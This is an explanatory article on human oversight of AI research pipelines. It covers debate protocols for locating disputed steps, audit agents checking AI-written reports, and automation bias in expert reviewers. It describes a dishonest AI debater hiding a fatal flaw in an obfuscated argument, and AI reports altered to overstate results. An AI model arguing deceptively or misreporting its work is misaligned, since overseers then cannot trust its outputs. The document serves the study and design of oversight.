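| If you answer "A" or "B" | The pipeline spends about 20 hours on further analysis of that gene. |
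| If you answer "both" | The pipeline analyses both genes, which takes about 40 hours. |
| If you answer "these data can't show which" | The pipeline marks the gene as unresolved, stops work that depends on it and asks its operators whether to pay for the experiment. |

The wording of the claim matters. In a dispute over whether gene A or gene B contributes to heart disease, a geneticist who is asked only whether gene A plays a part could say yes without settling the dispute, since gene B might play a part too.

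Knowing the consequences of each answer lets the scientist judge how sure she needs to be. It also helps the operators decide whether to ask her at all, because a question isn't worth her time if the pipeline would do the same thing whatever she answered.

The request leaves out the pipeline's verdict and confidence because they could sway the scientist. The analysis agent shouldn't write the case for gene B, because it has already argued for gene A. Each reviewer can state the evidence for its side within the same word limit and link each item to the record.

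### Debate as a way to find the disputed step

The reviewers in the gene case could name the point of dispute, but in a long calculation, two agents may reach different results without knowing where they diverge. One way to find out is *debate*, a method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018) for training AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two agents answer the same question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. Training rewards an agent only for winning, so it gains by exposing the other agent's mistakes. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and the researchers say experiments have to test this in each setting.

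*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a software example of how a debate follows a single line of argument. One agent submits a large change to a program, and the other claims that a particular function returns a wrong value. The first agent traces the function step by step, and the second disputes a step that uses an outside library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the installed version behaves differently. The human judge then only has to check which version is installed.

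In a calculation, the agents can find the disputed step by repeated halving, for example when Alice presents a 64-step derivation and Bob thinks the result is wrong.

1. Alice states the intermediate result after step 32.
2. If Bob rejects this result, they continue with steps 1 to 32. If he accepts it, they continue with steps 33 to 64.
3. Alice states the result halfway through the remaining steps, and Bob again accepts or rejects it.

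Six halvings reduce the disputed part from 64 steps to one. Alice and Bob now agree on the line before that step and disagree about the line after it, so the human has only that step to check. If each step takes 15 minutes to check, the human spends 15 minutes instead of 16 hours. A derivation twice as long would need only one more halving.

Irving and colleagues show that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can make only quick checks can use debate to settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

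The halving procedure needs three conditions:

- The human can judge each step alone, without the rest of the derivation.
- An honest Bob can tell every time which half contains the mistake.
- Each step gives the same result whenever someone repeats it, so the calculation doesn't involve chance.

The human can't settle whether gene A or gene B is responsible by judging each step alone. The answer depends on weighing several pieces of evidence together, and the conclusion can be wrong even if every piece is correct. Halving could find a mistake in the code that counts patients, but it couldn't settle this dispute.

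The 2018 theory also gave both agents unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the honest agent might need an exponential number of steps. The paper's version of debate needs far fewer steps and allows for randomness, but the agents have to write out the entire argument in a form that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument in this form can be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own computation is short.

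### Flaws that nobody can locate

Someone may know that an argument is wrong and still be unable to find the wrong step. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano called this the problem of *obfuscated arguments*. They had tested debate with human judges and debaters. According to their summary, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, and they had no solution to this problem.

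Brown-Cohen and colleagues use prime numbers to illustrate the problem. Alice claims that a very large number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. She divides the smaller numbers into, say, 64 ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. A fast test shows Bob that the number isn't prime, so he knows at least one of her 64 claims is false. To find out which, he would have to factor the number, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. If he picks a range at random, Alice's claim about that range is probably true, and she wins.

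The judge can't rule against an argument just because it is long, since honest arguments can be long too. In the gene pipeline, the analysis agent might support gene A with dozens of plausible statements about databases. Other studies might rule out the conclusion without showing the Critic which statement is false. A request to the geneticist should therefore include the Critic's reason for doubting the conclusion, even if the Critic has found no faulty step.

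#### Estimates instead of accusations

The 2025 paper proposes a method called *prover-estimator debate*. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each one is to be true, instead of having to find the flaw. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat these steps with that subclaim until they reach one that a human can judge. Alice gains points if Bob was wrong in the direction she named and loses points if he was wrong in the other.

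Suppose a human can judge each of Alice's four subclaims, one of them is false, and neither agent can tell which. Bob can still reject her overall claim by saying that exactly one subclaim is false and giving each a 75 per cent chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and calls his estimate too low, she gains 0.25 points in three cases out of four and loses 0.75 in the other. Her average gain is (3 × 0.25 − 0.75) ÷ 4 = 0, so she does not benefit from the flaw being hidden.

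Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can win against any Bob, and that an honest Bob can hold a dishonest Alice to a low average score without needing much more computing power than she has. The proof has several assumptions:

- Alice can keep dividing the claim until a human can judge the parts, and the human judges them correctly.
- An honest Alice knows the answer to every subclaim.
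- Alice makes only a few subclaims at a time. For q subclaims, the limit on Bob's computing effort includes a factor of 2³^q, which is 64 for two subclaims but almost 17 million for eight.
- The argument is *stable*, which means that small errors in the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion.

The paper expresses stability with a number, ρ. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. Suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works. A quarter of these favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If each has a 1/4 probability of being wrong, the conclusion can therefore be certain to be wrong, so ρ is 4.

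A less stable argument gives an honest Alice a smaller guaranteed score. In a debate with d levels of subclaims, the guarantee is 1 ÷ ρ^(d+1), which is 1/256 for ρ = 4 and three levels. A correct argument that is very sensitive to the exact probabilities may lose. The researchers accept this because the method can't distinguish such an argument from a false one with a hidden flaw. In a research pipeline, this would cause a false alarm rather than a missed error.

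The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because of how it defined stability, and the July 2026 version corrects this. The result is still a proof about idealised agents. It doesn't show that real language models would learn to play this way or that a scientific question would divide so neatly.

### How much the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how little of a debate the judge has to inspect. They count in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. In a procedure called *cross-examination*, Alice writes out every intermediate result at once, and Bob points to one step that he says doesn't follow. If the calculation has s steps, each with two inputs and a yes-or-no result, the judge has to read at most

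log₂(s) + 3 bits

The judge needs log₂(s) bits to see which of the s steps Bob chose, one bit for Alice's result at that step, and two for its inputs. The total is 9 bits for 64 steps and about 23 for a million. For any problem that debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

This result assumes the agents have unlimited computing power, so it doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. Bits also don't measure working time, since a geneticist may need a day to answer one yes-or-no question about a liver experiment.

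The result also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake. If each debate comes down to a single step, a geneticist who misjudges 20 per cent of such steps will decide 20 per cent of the debates wrongly, even if both agents play perfectly. But a short question is easier to put to several people. If three geneticists each had this error rate and made their errors independently, their majority would be wrong about 10 per cent of the time.

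### Human judges and persuasive arguments

The first debate experiment, by Irving and colleagues, used an image classifier as the judge. The classifier had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels, and its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent when two agents competed to choose the pixels. A human judge, unlike the classifier, reacts to how the agents word their arguments.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested how strongly wording affects people who judge debates between AIs. The debates were about four detective stories with known culprits. In each one, one AI accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The judges read the debate but not the story. For most debates, the researchers had an AI rewrite one side's arguments to place selected information early, add length, use jargon or include logical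 fallacies.

The 369 participants, recruited online, each judged one debate and earned a small bonus for naming the culprit. The rewriting moved verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own, so the study doesn't show which of them work.

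The experiment may overstate the danger for two reasons. The researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it had swayed at least one of six AI judges towards the rewritten side and none away from it. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent had no chance to expose a fallacy or explain the jargon, which is meant to be the main protection in a debate. But the experiment may also understate the danger, because its agents were only following prompts, and agents trained to win might become far more persuasive.

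The study had no group that read a single report without an opponent, so it doesn't show that judges would do better without debate. Liu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which debate helped judges who lacked expertise or information.

A fixed form can reduce some of these influences on the geneticist. The pipeline can give both sides the same word limit, require plain wording and choose at random which gene comes first.

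### Asking questions about the record

The geneticist may also need information that the request left out. The audit agents in *DiscoveryAgent* can look it up in the saved records of a run. In read-only mode, an audit agent can't change files or fetch pages from the web. In another mode, it can run code in a separate folder to reproduce a result or try a new analysis, so the original stays intact.

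The researchers used the second mode in the project on autoimmune disease. The system had found that "relay genes", which both respond to and influence many other genes, were especially likely to be suitable drug targets. The original run had not accounted for how thoroughly scientists had already studied each gene. When the re-analysis did, the pattern weakened, and only the link with small-molecule drugs held up.

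#### An auditor working alone

A test with planted false statements measured how well an AI auditor can find errors without a scientist's help. The researchers took 50 claims from the report of each of three AI systems and altered 25 of them to make the results look better, for example by raising a number or removing a caveat. They did this five times with different selections. An auditor based on GPT-5.6 Sol then had to identify the altered claims.

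With DiscoveryAgent's records, the auditor achieved an F1 score of 0.965, where F1 combines precision and recall in the same way as Ask-F1. Without the records, it scored 0.268. Flagging every claim would have scored higher, at 0.667, because half the claims were false.

Real reports probably contain a smaller share of false claims than the test did, so a larger share of the auditor's flags would be false alarms. If its precision and recall were both 0.965 in the test, it wrongly flagged about 3.5 per cent of the true claims. At the same error rates, about 59 per cent of its flags would be right in a report where 5 per cent of claims are false.

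The test also measures only whether a report matches its record. If the gene pipeline analysed a table without liver data for gene B and described that analysis accurately, the auditor could find nothing wrong with the report.

#### Reviewers with an audit agent

A separate study tested whether audit agents help people. The researchers had AI write a paper about an earlier run on protein mutations, then inserted 36 errors, leaving out any that were too obvious or almost impossible to find. They randomly split eight machine-learning researchers into two groups of four and gave everyone the code and an hour to review the paper. One group also got the checkpoints and an audit agent. The other could search the code for keywords but couldn't use AI tools.

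Three headline figures come from these two experiments, and they measure different things:

| Published figure | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 96.5% | F1 score of the AI auditor working alone | 0.965 with the record, 0.268 without |
| Nine times | Share of the human reviewers' findings that matched a seeded error | 14 of 33 (42.4%) with an audit agent, 1 of 21 (4.8%) without |
| 14 times | Different seeded errors found per human reviewer | 3.50 with an audit agent, 0.25 without |

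The difference between the groups is large, but both ratios depend on a single success in the group without an audit agent. If that group had found one more seeded error, "14 times" would have been "seven times". Even with an audit agent, reviewers missed about 90 per cent of the seeded errors in the hour they had.

*DiscoveryAgent* describes the result as 14 times more "valid errors", but the count includes only seeded errors, not any genuine mistakes reviewers found in the AI-written paper. Because one group had both AI help and the checkpoints while the other had neither, the study doesn't show whether an audit agent is better than an ordinary chatbot with access to the same files.

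### Depending on another AI

A scientist who uses an audit agent relies on one AI to check another. DiscoveryAgent's coding agent and its standard audit agents both run on Anthropic's agent software. If their underlying models are also related, they may make correlated errors. In the automated test, Claude models had inserted the errors, so the researchers used OpenAI models as auditors.

When an audit agent reports an error that isn't there, the scientist can check the report against the record. In the human study, one reviewer challenged an alleged statistical error by pointing to a figure in the paper. The audit agent acknowledged that the two numbers measured different things and withdrew its claim. The correction was sensible, but an agent that gives in too easily might also withdraw a valid objection.

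Omissions are harder to catch. If the audit agent overlooks an error, the scientist gets nothing to check. Similarly, the geneticist who receives a written request can test the listed evidence for gene B but not the evidence the reviewers left out.

People also overlook errors without AI help, so banning it doesn't solve this problem. The four reviewers without an audit agent found one seeded error in a combined four hours. It is more useful to compare how many errors a scientist misses with and without the audit agent, which a pipeline's operators can measure by seeding errors in its records. They can also have the scientist read a few randomly chosen parts of the record, so that she doesn't see only what the audit agent selects.

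## Rubber-stamping: how to detect it and what reduces it

Even a well-written request achieves little if the geneticist approves gene A just because the pipeline proposed it. The log would still record an expert review. Her approval rate is the easiest figure for the pipeline's operators to collect, but it can't show whether she checks the claims.

### What an approval rate hides

Two reviewers with the same approval rate can catch very different numbers of errors. Suppose two geneticists each review the same 100 gene claims, which include 5 errors, and each approves 95 per cent of them. One rejects all 5 errors. The other rejects 5 claims at random, so on average she catches 5 × 5 ÷ 100 = 0.25 errors.

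The next table adds a reviewer who approves everything and one who rejects half the claims at random. The gap in the last column is the share of correct claims a reviewer approves minus the share of wrong claims she approves.

| Reviewer | Claims approved | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects exactly the 5 errors | 95% | 0% | 0% | 100 points |
| Rejects 5 claims at random | 95% | 95% | 5% | 0 |
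| Approves everything | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Rejects half at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Rubber-stamping means that approval doesn't depend on whether the result is right, so the gap between the approval rates for right and wrong results is zero. The gap can also be zero for a strict reviewer. The last reviewer rejects ten times as many claims as the first and has a much lower miss rate than the second, but her verdicts contain no information about which claims are wrong. The gap equals 1 − m − f, where m is the miss rate and f is the false alarm rate, so operators need both rates to calculate it.

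They also need to know which claims were wrong, which can take months of experiments to find out. Quicker indicators are unreliable. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, proposes tracking how often clinicians disagree with a system, and says the idea still needs validation. A sudden fall in disagreement may be a good reason to look closer, but the first two reviewers in the table disagree with the pipeline equally often, so that rate can't distinguish them.

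Review time is no better a measure. ASAPbio, a group that catalogues experiments in peer review, describes a trial in which training helped reviewers for the medical journal BMJ find more major errors without spending longer on each review. A very quick review of a long report is suspicious, but one that takes longer isn't necessarily more careful.

### Whose mistake was it?

A high miss rate doesn't show that the pipeline misled the expert, since she might have made the same mistake alone. Some studies count every match with a wrong suggestion as automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of radiology residents, scores responses this way, so a resident who would have chosen the same wrong category without the AI also counts as biased.

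Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, avoid this by asking people for an answer before they see the advice and again afterwards. They then calculate two shares:

- *relative AI reliance*: of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer
- *relative self-reliance*: of the cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer

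As an invented example, a geneticist judges 100 yes-or-no gene claims before and after she sees the pipeline's verdict.

| | She is right at first | She is wrong at first |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline right | 70 | 15 |
| Pipeline wrong | 10 | 5 |

If she switches in 9 of the 15 cases where the pipeline could correct her, her relative AI reliance is 60 per cent. If she keeps her own answer in 4 of the 10 cases where the pipeline could mislead her, her relative self-reliance is 40 per cent. Her final answers are right on 83 claims (70 + 9 + 4), which is better than her first answers (80) but worse than the pipeline alone (85).

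Schemmer and colleagues call reliance *appropriate* only if the person with advice does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. The geneticist would meet this standard if she kept her own answer in 7 of the 10 cases, for a total of 86.

Both measures leave out cases where the person and the AI agree from the start, because nobody can tell whether the advice influenced the person. The geneticist and the pipeline are both wrong on five claims, and those errors would remain even if both of her reliance scores were perfect. The miss rate includes them, so operators should track it as well.

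### What peer reviewers miss without AI

Human review was unreliable long before AI systems began to write research reports. *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) analysed a trial with 607 BMJ reviewers. Each reviewer received the same three test papers during the study, and the researchers had inserted nine major and five minor methodological errors into each. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, so they missed about 70 per cent of the major errors.

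Reviewers detected biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments, more often than any other error. More than 60 per cent of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper spotted it, compared with less than 40 per cent of those who didn't recommend rejection. Many reviewers therefore let a paper through without noticing a flaw that can undermine a whole trial.

A reviewer can reject a bad paper without finding all nine errors, so the miss rate per error overstates how often bad papers get through. But an escalated gene claim may contain only one error, and a reviewer who misses it will approve a wrong result.

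Reviewers also overlook missing information. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers found only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials.

Journals can tolerate some of these misses because, as Gusev and Bernal Neira point out, publishing relies on authors to check their work before reviewers check it again. When agents write more than the researcher in charge can read, that first check is missing. The geneticist who receives a claim from a pipeline may be the first person to check it, so a miss rate of 70 per cent would do more damage there than at a journal.

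### Following wrong advice

Advice from an AI can make reviewers miss errors they would otherwise have found. The best-known experiment on this, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, a standard set of categories for how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists saw a suggested category for each image, which they believed came from an AI system but which the researchers had chosen. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

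| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The figures compare accuracy under correct and incorrect suggestions, without a baseline of no suggestions, so part of each drop may be a benefit from the correct ones. The system was also wrong on 12 of 40 images, which is much worse than systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the ratings. The experiment is strong evidence that wrong suggestions can sway experts, but weak evidence of how often this happens in hospitals.

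A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, found that an AI's false markings misled inexperienced readers but not very experienced ones. Nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's arteries on 20 scans, once with the AI's markings and once without. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers rated 63.3 per cent as unremarkable without the markings and only 23.3 per cent with them. Very experienced readers rated 63.3 per cent as unremarkable both times. Each group contributed only 30 readings per condition, so the study could have missed a small effect on the very experienced readers.

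An AI can also mislead reviewers by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71 per cent without the prompts to 39 per cent with them. If the gene pipeline's reviewer agents list three small objections, the geneticist may check those three and overlook a fourth problem that the agents missed.

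#### Doctors and chatbots

Language models give advice in fluent prose, which could make their errors more convincing, though Sánchez notes that none of the studies he reviewed tested this directly. A randomised trial showed that these errors can mislead doctors. In the trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI worked through six invented patient cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT. One group saw error-free suggestions, while the other saw suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, and the group with the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

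These physicians were still vulnerable after 20 hours of training. The trial doesn't show whether the training helped, because everyone in it had taken the course.

People can also be misled after a direct warning. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound practitioners, reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect AI advice even when they knew the system was unreliable.

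Reviewers may be misled about as much by a person's wrong advice as by an AI's. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. Diagnostic accuracy suffered to a similar extent in both cases. If the same is true here, replacing the pipeline's recommendation with a senior colleague's wouldn't make the geneticist's review any more independent.

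### Rejecting sound advice

Experts can also rely on AI too little. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, calls this "algorithmic aversion". In the gene case, a geneticist might dismiss a correct objection about gene B because it came from an AI.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) suggests how much a team can lose in this way. Fifty physicians worked through complex cases with their usual reference sources, and half of them could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent on the same cases.

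The trial didn't measure why the physicians gained so little. They may have stuck to their first impressions and dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them, or they may have asked GPT-4 the wrong questions. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the benefit of access runs from −4 to 8 points, so the trial rules out a large gain but not a modest one.

Schemmer and colleagues measured reluctance to switch more directly. About 200 online participants each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's verdict. Participants who saw the verdict without an explanation switched to correct advice only 29.6 per cent of the time when their first answer was wrong. When their first answer was right and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer 71.9 per cent of the time.

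A reluctance to change answers would be enough to produce both figures, because someone who never changed an answer would have a relative self-reliance of 100 per cent and a relative AI reliance of zero. Low reliance was also more sensible here than with a good system, because the researchers had selected the reviews so that half of the AI's advice was wrong. The participants weren't experts, and got only about 55 per cent right on their own.

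A measure against rubber-stamping can therefore fail by making the reviewer reject more of everything. If the geneticist's miss rate falls from 80 to 60 per cent while her false alarm rate rises from 10 to 30 per cent, she rejects 40 per cent of wrong claims instead of 20, and 30 per cent of right claims instead of 10. The gap between the two is still 10 points, so she has become stricter but no better at telling right claims from wrong ones.

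### Why checking lapses

#### Errors are rare

If 1 per cent of claims are wrong and the geneticist reviews 12 a week, she sees a wrong one about every eight weeks. If she approves it, she may not hear about the mistake for months, so she gets no sign in her daily work that she has stopped checking properly.

The share of errors in a queue may also change how strict a reviewer is. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the possibility that radiologists will unconsciously change how readily they call an image suspicious when AI triage gives them a list with an unusually high share of cancers.

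A good escalation rule reduces rubber-stamping because it gives the expert a queue in which errors are common. In the invented table of 200 gene claims, 65 per cent of the reviewer agent's objections (30 of 46) concerned wrong claims, whereas only 20 per cent of all the claims were wrong. A fixed checkpoint that sent the expert all 200 would give her four correct claims to read for every wrong one.

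#### Time is short and answers are hard to check

Sánchez notes that vigilance declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads. If 20 claims arrive each week and the geneticist has 12 hours to review them, she can spend an average of 36 minutes on each. If a proper check takes an hour, she has to skip part of the work, and accepting the pipeline's answer is the easiest way to save time.

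Some advice is much quicker to check than other advice. In a Swedish trial of breast screening with more than 105,000 women, AI support raised the number of cancers detected from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent. Sánchez suggests that AI assistance works well in such tasks because the system points to a spot the doctor can look at. A written diagnosis takes almost as much reasoning to check as to produce. Although the trials didn't test this hypothesis, it fits the gene case, where the geneticist can check a patient count in a minute but has to think through the whole problem to decide between gene A and gene B.

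Reviewers also tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which is called *anchoring*. A geneticist who reads "gene A" at the top of an AI's report may look for evidence that fits gene A and spend less time on gene B. If she forms her own answer first, she may anchor on that instead and resist good advice from the AI.

#### Supervisors lose practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that people who only supervise a machine lose the skills they need when it fails. Direct evidence of this with current AI is scarce. Sánchez found one study, which covered 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres who began using AI in routine colonoscopies to mark adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. The share of colonoscopies without AI in which they found adenomas fell from 28.4 per cent in the three months before they began using it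 to 22.4 per cent in the three months after.

This is only an early warning. The study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so different patients or seasonal changes could explain part of the drop. It also doesn't show whether the endoscopists lost skill or were just less attentive without the markings, or how long the effect lasts.

In a survey reported by Scientific American, 77 per cent of US physicians and 70 per cent of US nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

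Researchers who start out with AI may never acquire the skills. Infobae recounts a feature by Elie Dolgin in *Nature* of 24 September 2026 about AI co-scientists. Anna Pertl, a doctoral student at the Whitehead Institute, asked Google's Co-Scientist for ways to attack MYC, a protein that runs out of control in most cancers. Before the main run, she and a colleague spent almost an hour correcting the system, which had confused the drug with the protein clusters they wanted to target. Overnight it produced 108 strategies and discarded all but one, an idea nobody in the laboratory had considered. When Pertl later repeated the request, limiting the project to the time and budget of a doctorate, the system found no workable hypothesis.

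Noticing the initial misunderstanding took knowledge of cancer biology. The *Nature* feature argues from interviews and examples that judging AI-generated ideas may require more expertise than ever, while students get fewer chances to build it by doing the work themselves. It will take years to measure whether scientists trained with AI become worse reviewers.

Regular practice without AI is the obvious precaution. Working out one claim a week from the raw data would take the geneticist at least one of her 12 hours. Sánchez proposes regular tests of unassisted skill, which could show whether this practice is enough.

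### What reduces rubber-stamping

#### Judging first

The geneticist can read the evidence for both genes and record her verdict and her confidence before she sees the pipeline's conclusion. This should prevent her from anchoring on its answer. Sánchez includes this step in his description of well-calibrated reliance, though as a concept and not as a finding.

The experiments above provide little evidence on whether judging before seeing the advice reduces rubber-stamping. All the participants in the hotel-review study judged first, so the study has no comparison group that saw the advice straight away. Their low rate of switching to correct advice suggests that judging first could make people stick with their own wrong answers.

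A stronger reason to have her judge first is that operators need her first verdict to calculate relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, and to tell whether the pipeline helps or misleads her. If recording it adds 15 minutes to a one-hour review, then in 12 hours she can handle about 9 or 10 claims instead of 12. The operators could save some of that time by asking for a first verdict on only one claim in four.

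#### Explanations

Having the AI explain its advice may not reduce blind acceptance, because explanations mainly lead people to accept more advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. Participants rejected wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could be chance. The overall score for appropriate reliance rose, but the researchers warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from wrong advice.

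The hotel-review experiment had a similar outcome. For half of the participants, the system highlighted the words that had influenced its verdict. This raised relative AI reliance from 29.6 to 38.9 per cent, while relative self-reliance fell from 71.9 to 69.5 per cent. Schemmer and colleagues argue that people weren't simply following more advice, because relative self-reliance would then have fallen significantly. But the data are too imprecise to settle this, since they are compatible with a fall of as much as 10 points. Even with the highlighting, participants did not do clearly better than they had alone.

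Earlier research is mixed on whether explanations help people rely on AI appropriately. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) concludes that they often have not and sometimes make reliance worse, although a few studies found that people given explanations did better than either the AI or people working alone.

Pointing people to evidence looks more promising than giving them explanations. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large preregistered experiment with language models in which explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Reliance on incorrect answers fell when sources were cited or when the explanations had visible inconsistencies. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the underlying evidence tended to trust the AI less, while those who used its explanations tended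 to trust it more. The correlations were small and don't show which came first. One participant's comment suggests that distrust led to checking: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

A link to the table row where gene B's liver data should be is therefore probably more useful to the geneticist than a paragraph on why the pipeline ranks gene A higher. But following ten links at three minutes each would take half of a one-hour review, so the request should link only to evidence that could change her answer.

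#### Warnings and forced reflection

A warning about a particular case can reduce rubber-stamping where general caution doesn't. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI assessed six patient cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other group (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

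This is one of the few remedies tested on experts in a randomised trial, and reading a traffic light takes seconds. But the trial tested the two cues together, so it can't show which one helped. It also used deliberately inserted errors, which other models may detect fairly easily. When several models make the same mistake, the light may turn green on a wrong claim and make the geneticist more confident in it. If the other models disagree with a claim, the pipeline could already escalate it for that reason, so the light would help most with claims that go to her anyway.

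Seeing the system's own output and confidence made practised raters less accurate in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues. Showing reviewers a rating by separate models may be safer, but operators should test this on their own reviewers.

Forced reflection is a less specific remedy. The interface could, for example, make the geneticist wait two minutes or write down one way the claim could be false before she can approve it. This could make her more suspicious of every claim. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes an evaluation of three other measures against over-reliance on language models. All three reduced over-reliance in at least some settings, but they generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, and some participants became more confident after making a poor decision. At five minutes per claim, forced reflection on 12 claims would take an hour.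 Operators should compare the geneticist's miss rate and false alarm rate before and after they introduce it.

#### Training

Training in error detection has small and short-lived effects. In the BMJ trial, trained reviewers initially found significantly more major errors than the control group, but according to ASAPbio's summary, the benefit was no longer apparent six months later. The trained reviewers had also become more likely to recommend rejection.

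Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, examined ten studies and concluded that training may slightly help reviewers detect errors. A 20-hour course would take almost two weeks of the geneticist's review time. If the effect fades within six months, she would have to repeat the course about twice a year.

#### Narrower questions

Reviewers may do better when they have to answer specific questions. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* tested an online tool that takes reviewers through the information a clinical trial report should contain. Trained early-career researchers who used it detected inadequate reporting more accurately than the journals' usual process. They were also different people from the usual reviewers and had extra training, so the tool may explain only part of the difference. Complete reporting also doesn't guarantee that a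 report is correct.

Reminders are much weaker than required questions, and reviewers can ignore them more easily. Cochrane found that emails asking reviewers to check the items on a reporting checklist probably make little or no difference to how complete the published reports are.

The pipeline can also narrow the possible answers. The request in the gene case offers four specific answers instead of an "approve" button, so the geneticist has to take a position on the disputed point. This probably saves time, but it works less well when the right answer isn't listed or the error lies outside the questions. In the autoimmune project, a checklist about statistics wouldn't have revealed that the agent treated all genes starting with "CD" as one family. A free-text field and a few minutes to browse the record would give the expert a chance to find such an error.

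#### Recorded reasons

An approval that includes a reason gives more information than a signature alone. Sánchez cites the medical ethicist Daniel Sokol's advice that clinicians should be able to give a reason for accepting or rejecting an AI's recommendation, beyond the fact that the AI made it, and should record that reason. This is professional advice and has not been tested as a way to reduce errors.

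Asking people why they changed their answer after seeing an AI's output can help detect passive acceptance. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents read mammograms, saw an AI's output and gave a reason for each change they made. When they changed the category, their reasons were split fairly evenly: the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, they trusted the AI more than their first judgement, or the reason was something else or unclear. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. Citing something overlooked suggests that the resident looked at the image again, while citing only trust may mean that the resident was just reassured.

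A geneticist in a hurry can paste a sentence from the pipeline's report into the reason field, so the form should ask for something she has checked herself, such as "I opened the expression table, and it has no liver data for gene B". At five minutes per claim, checking 12 claims a week takes one hour. An auditor can also verify her answers later.

### Seeded errors

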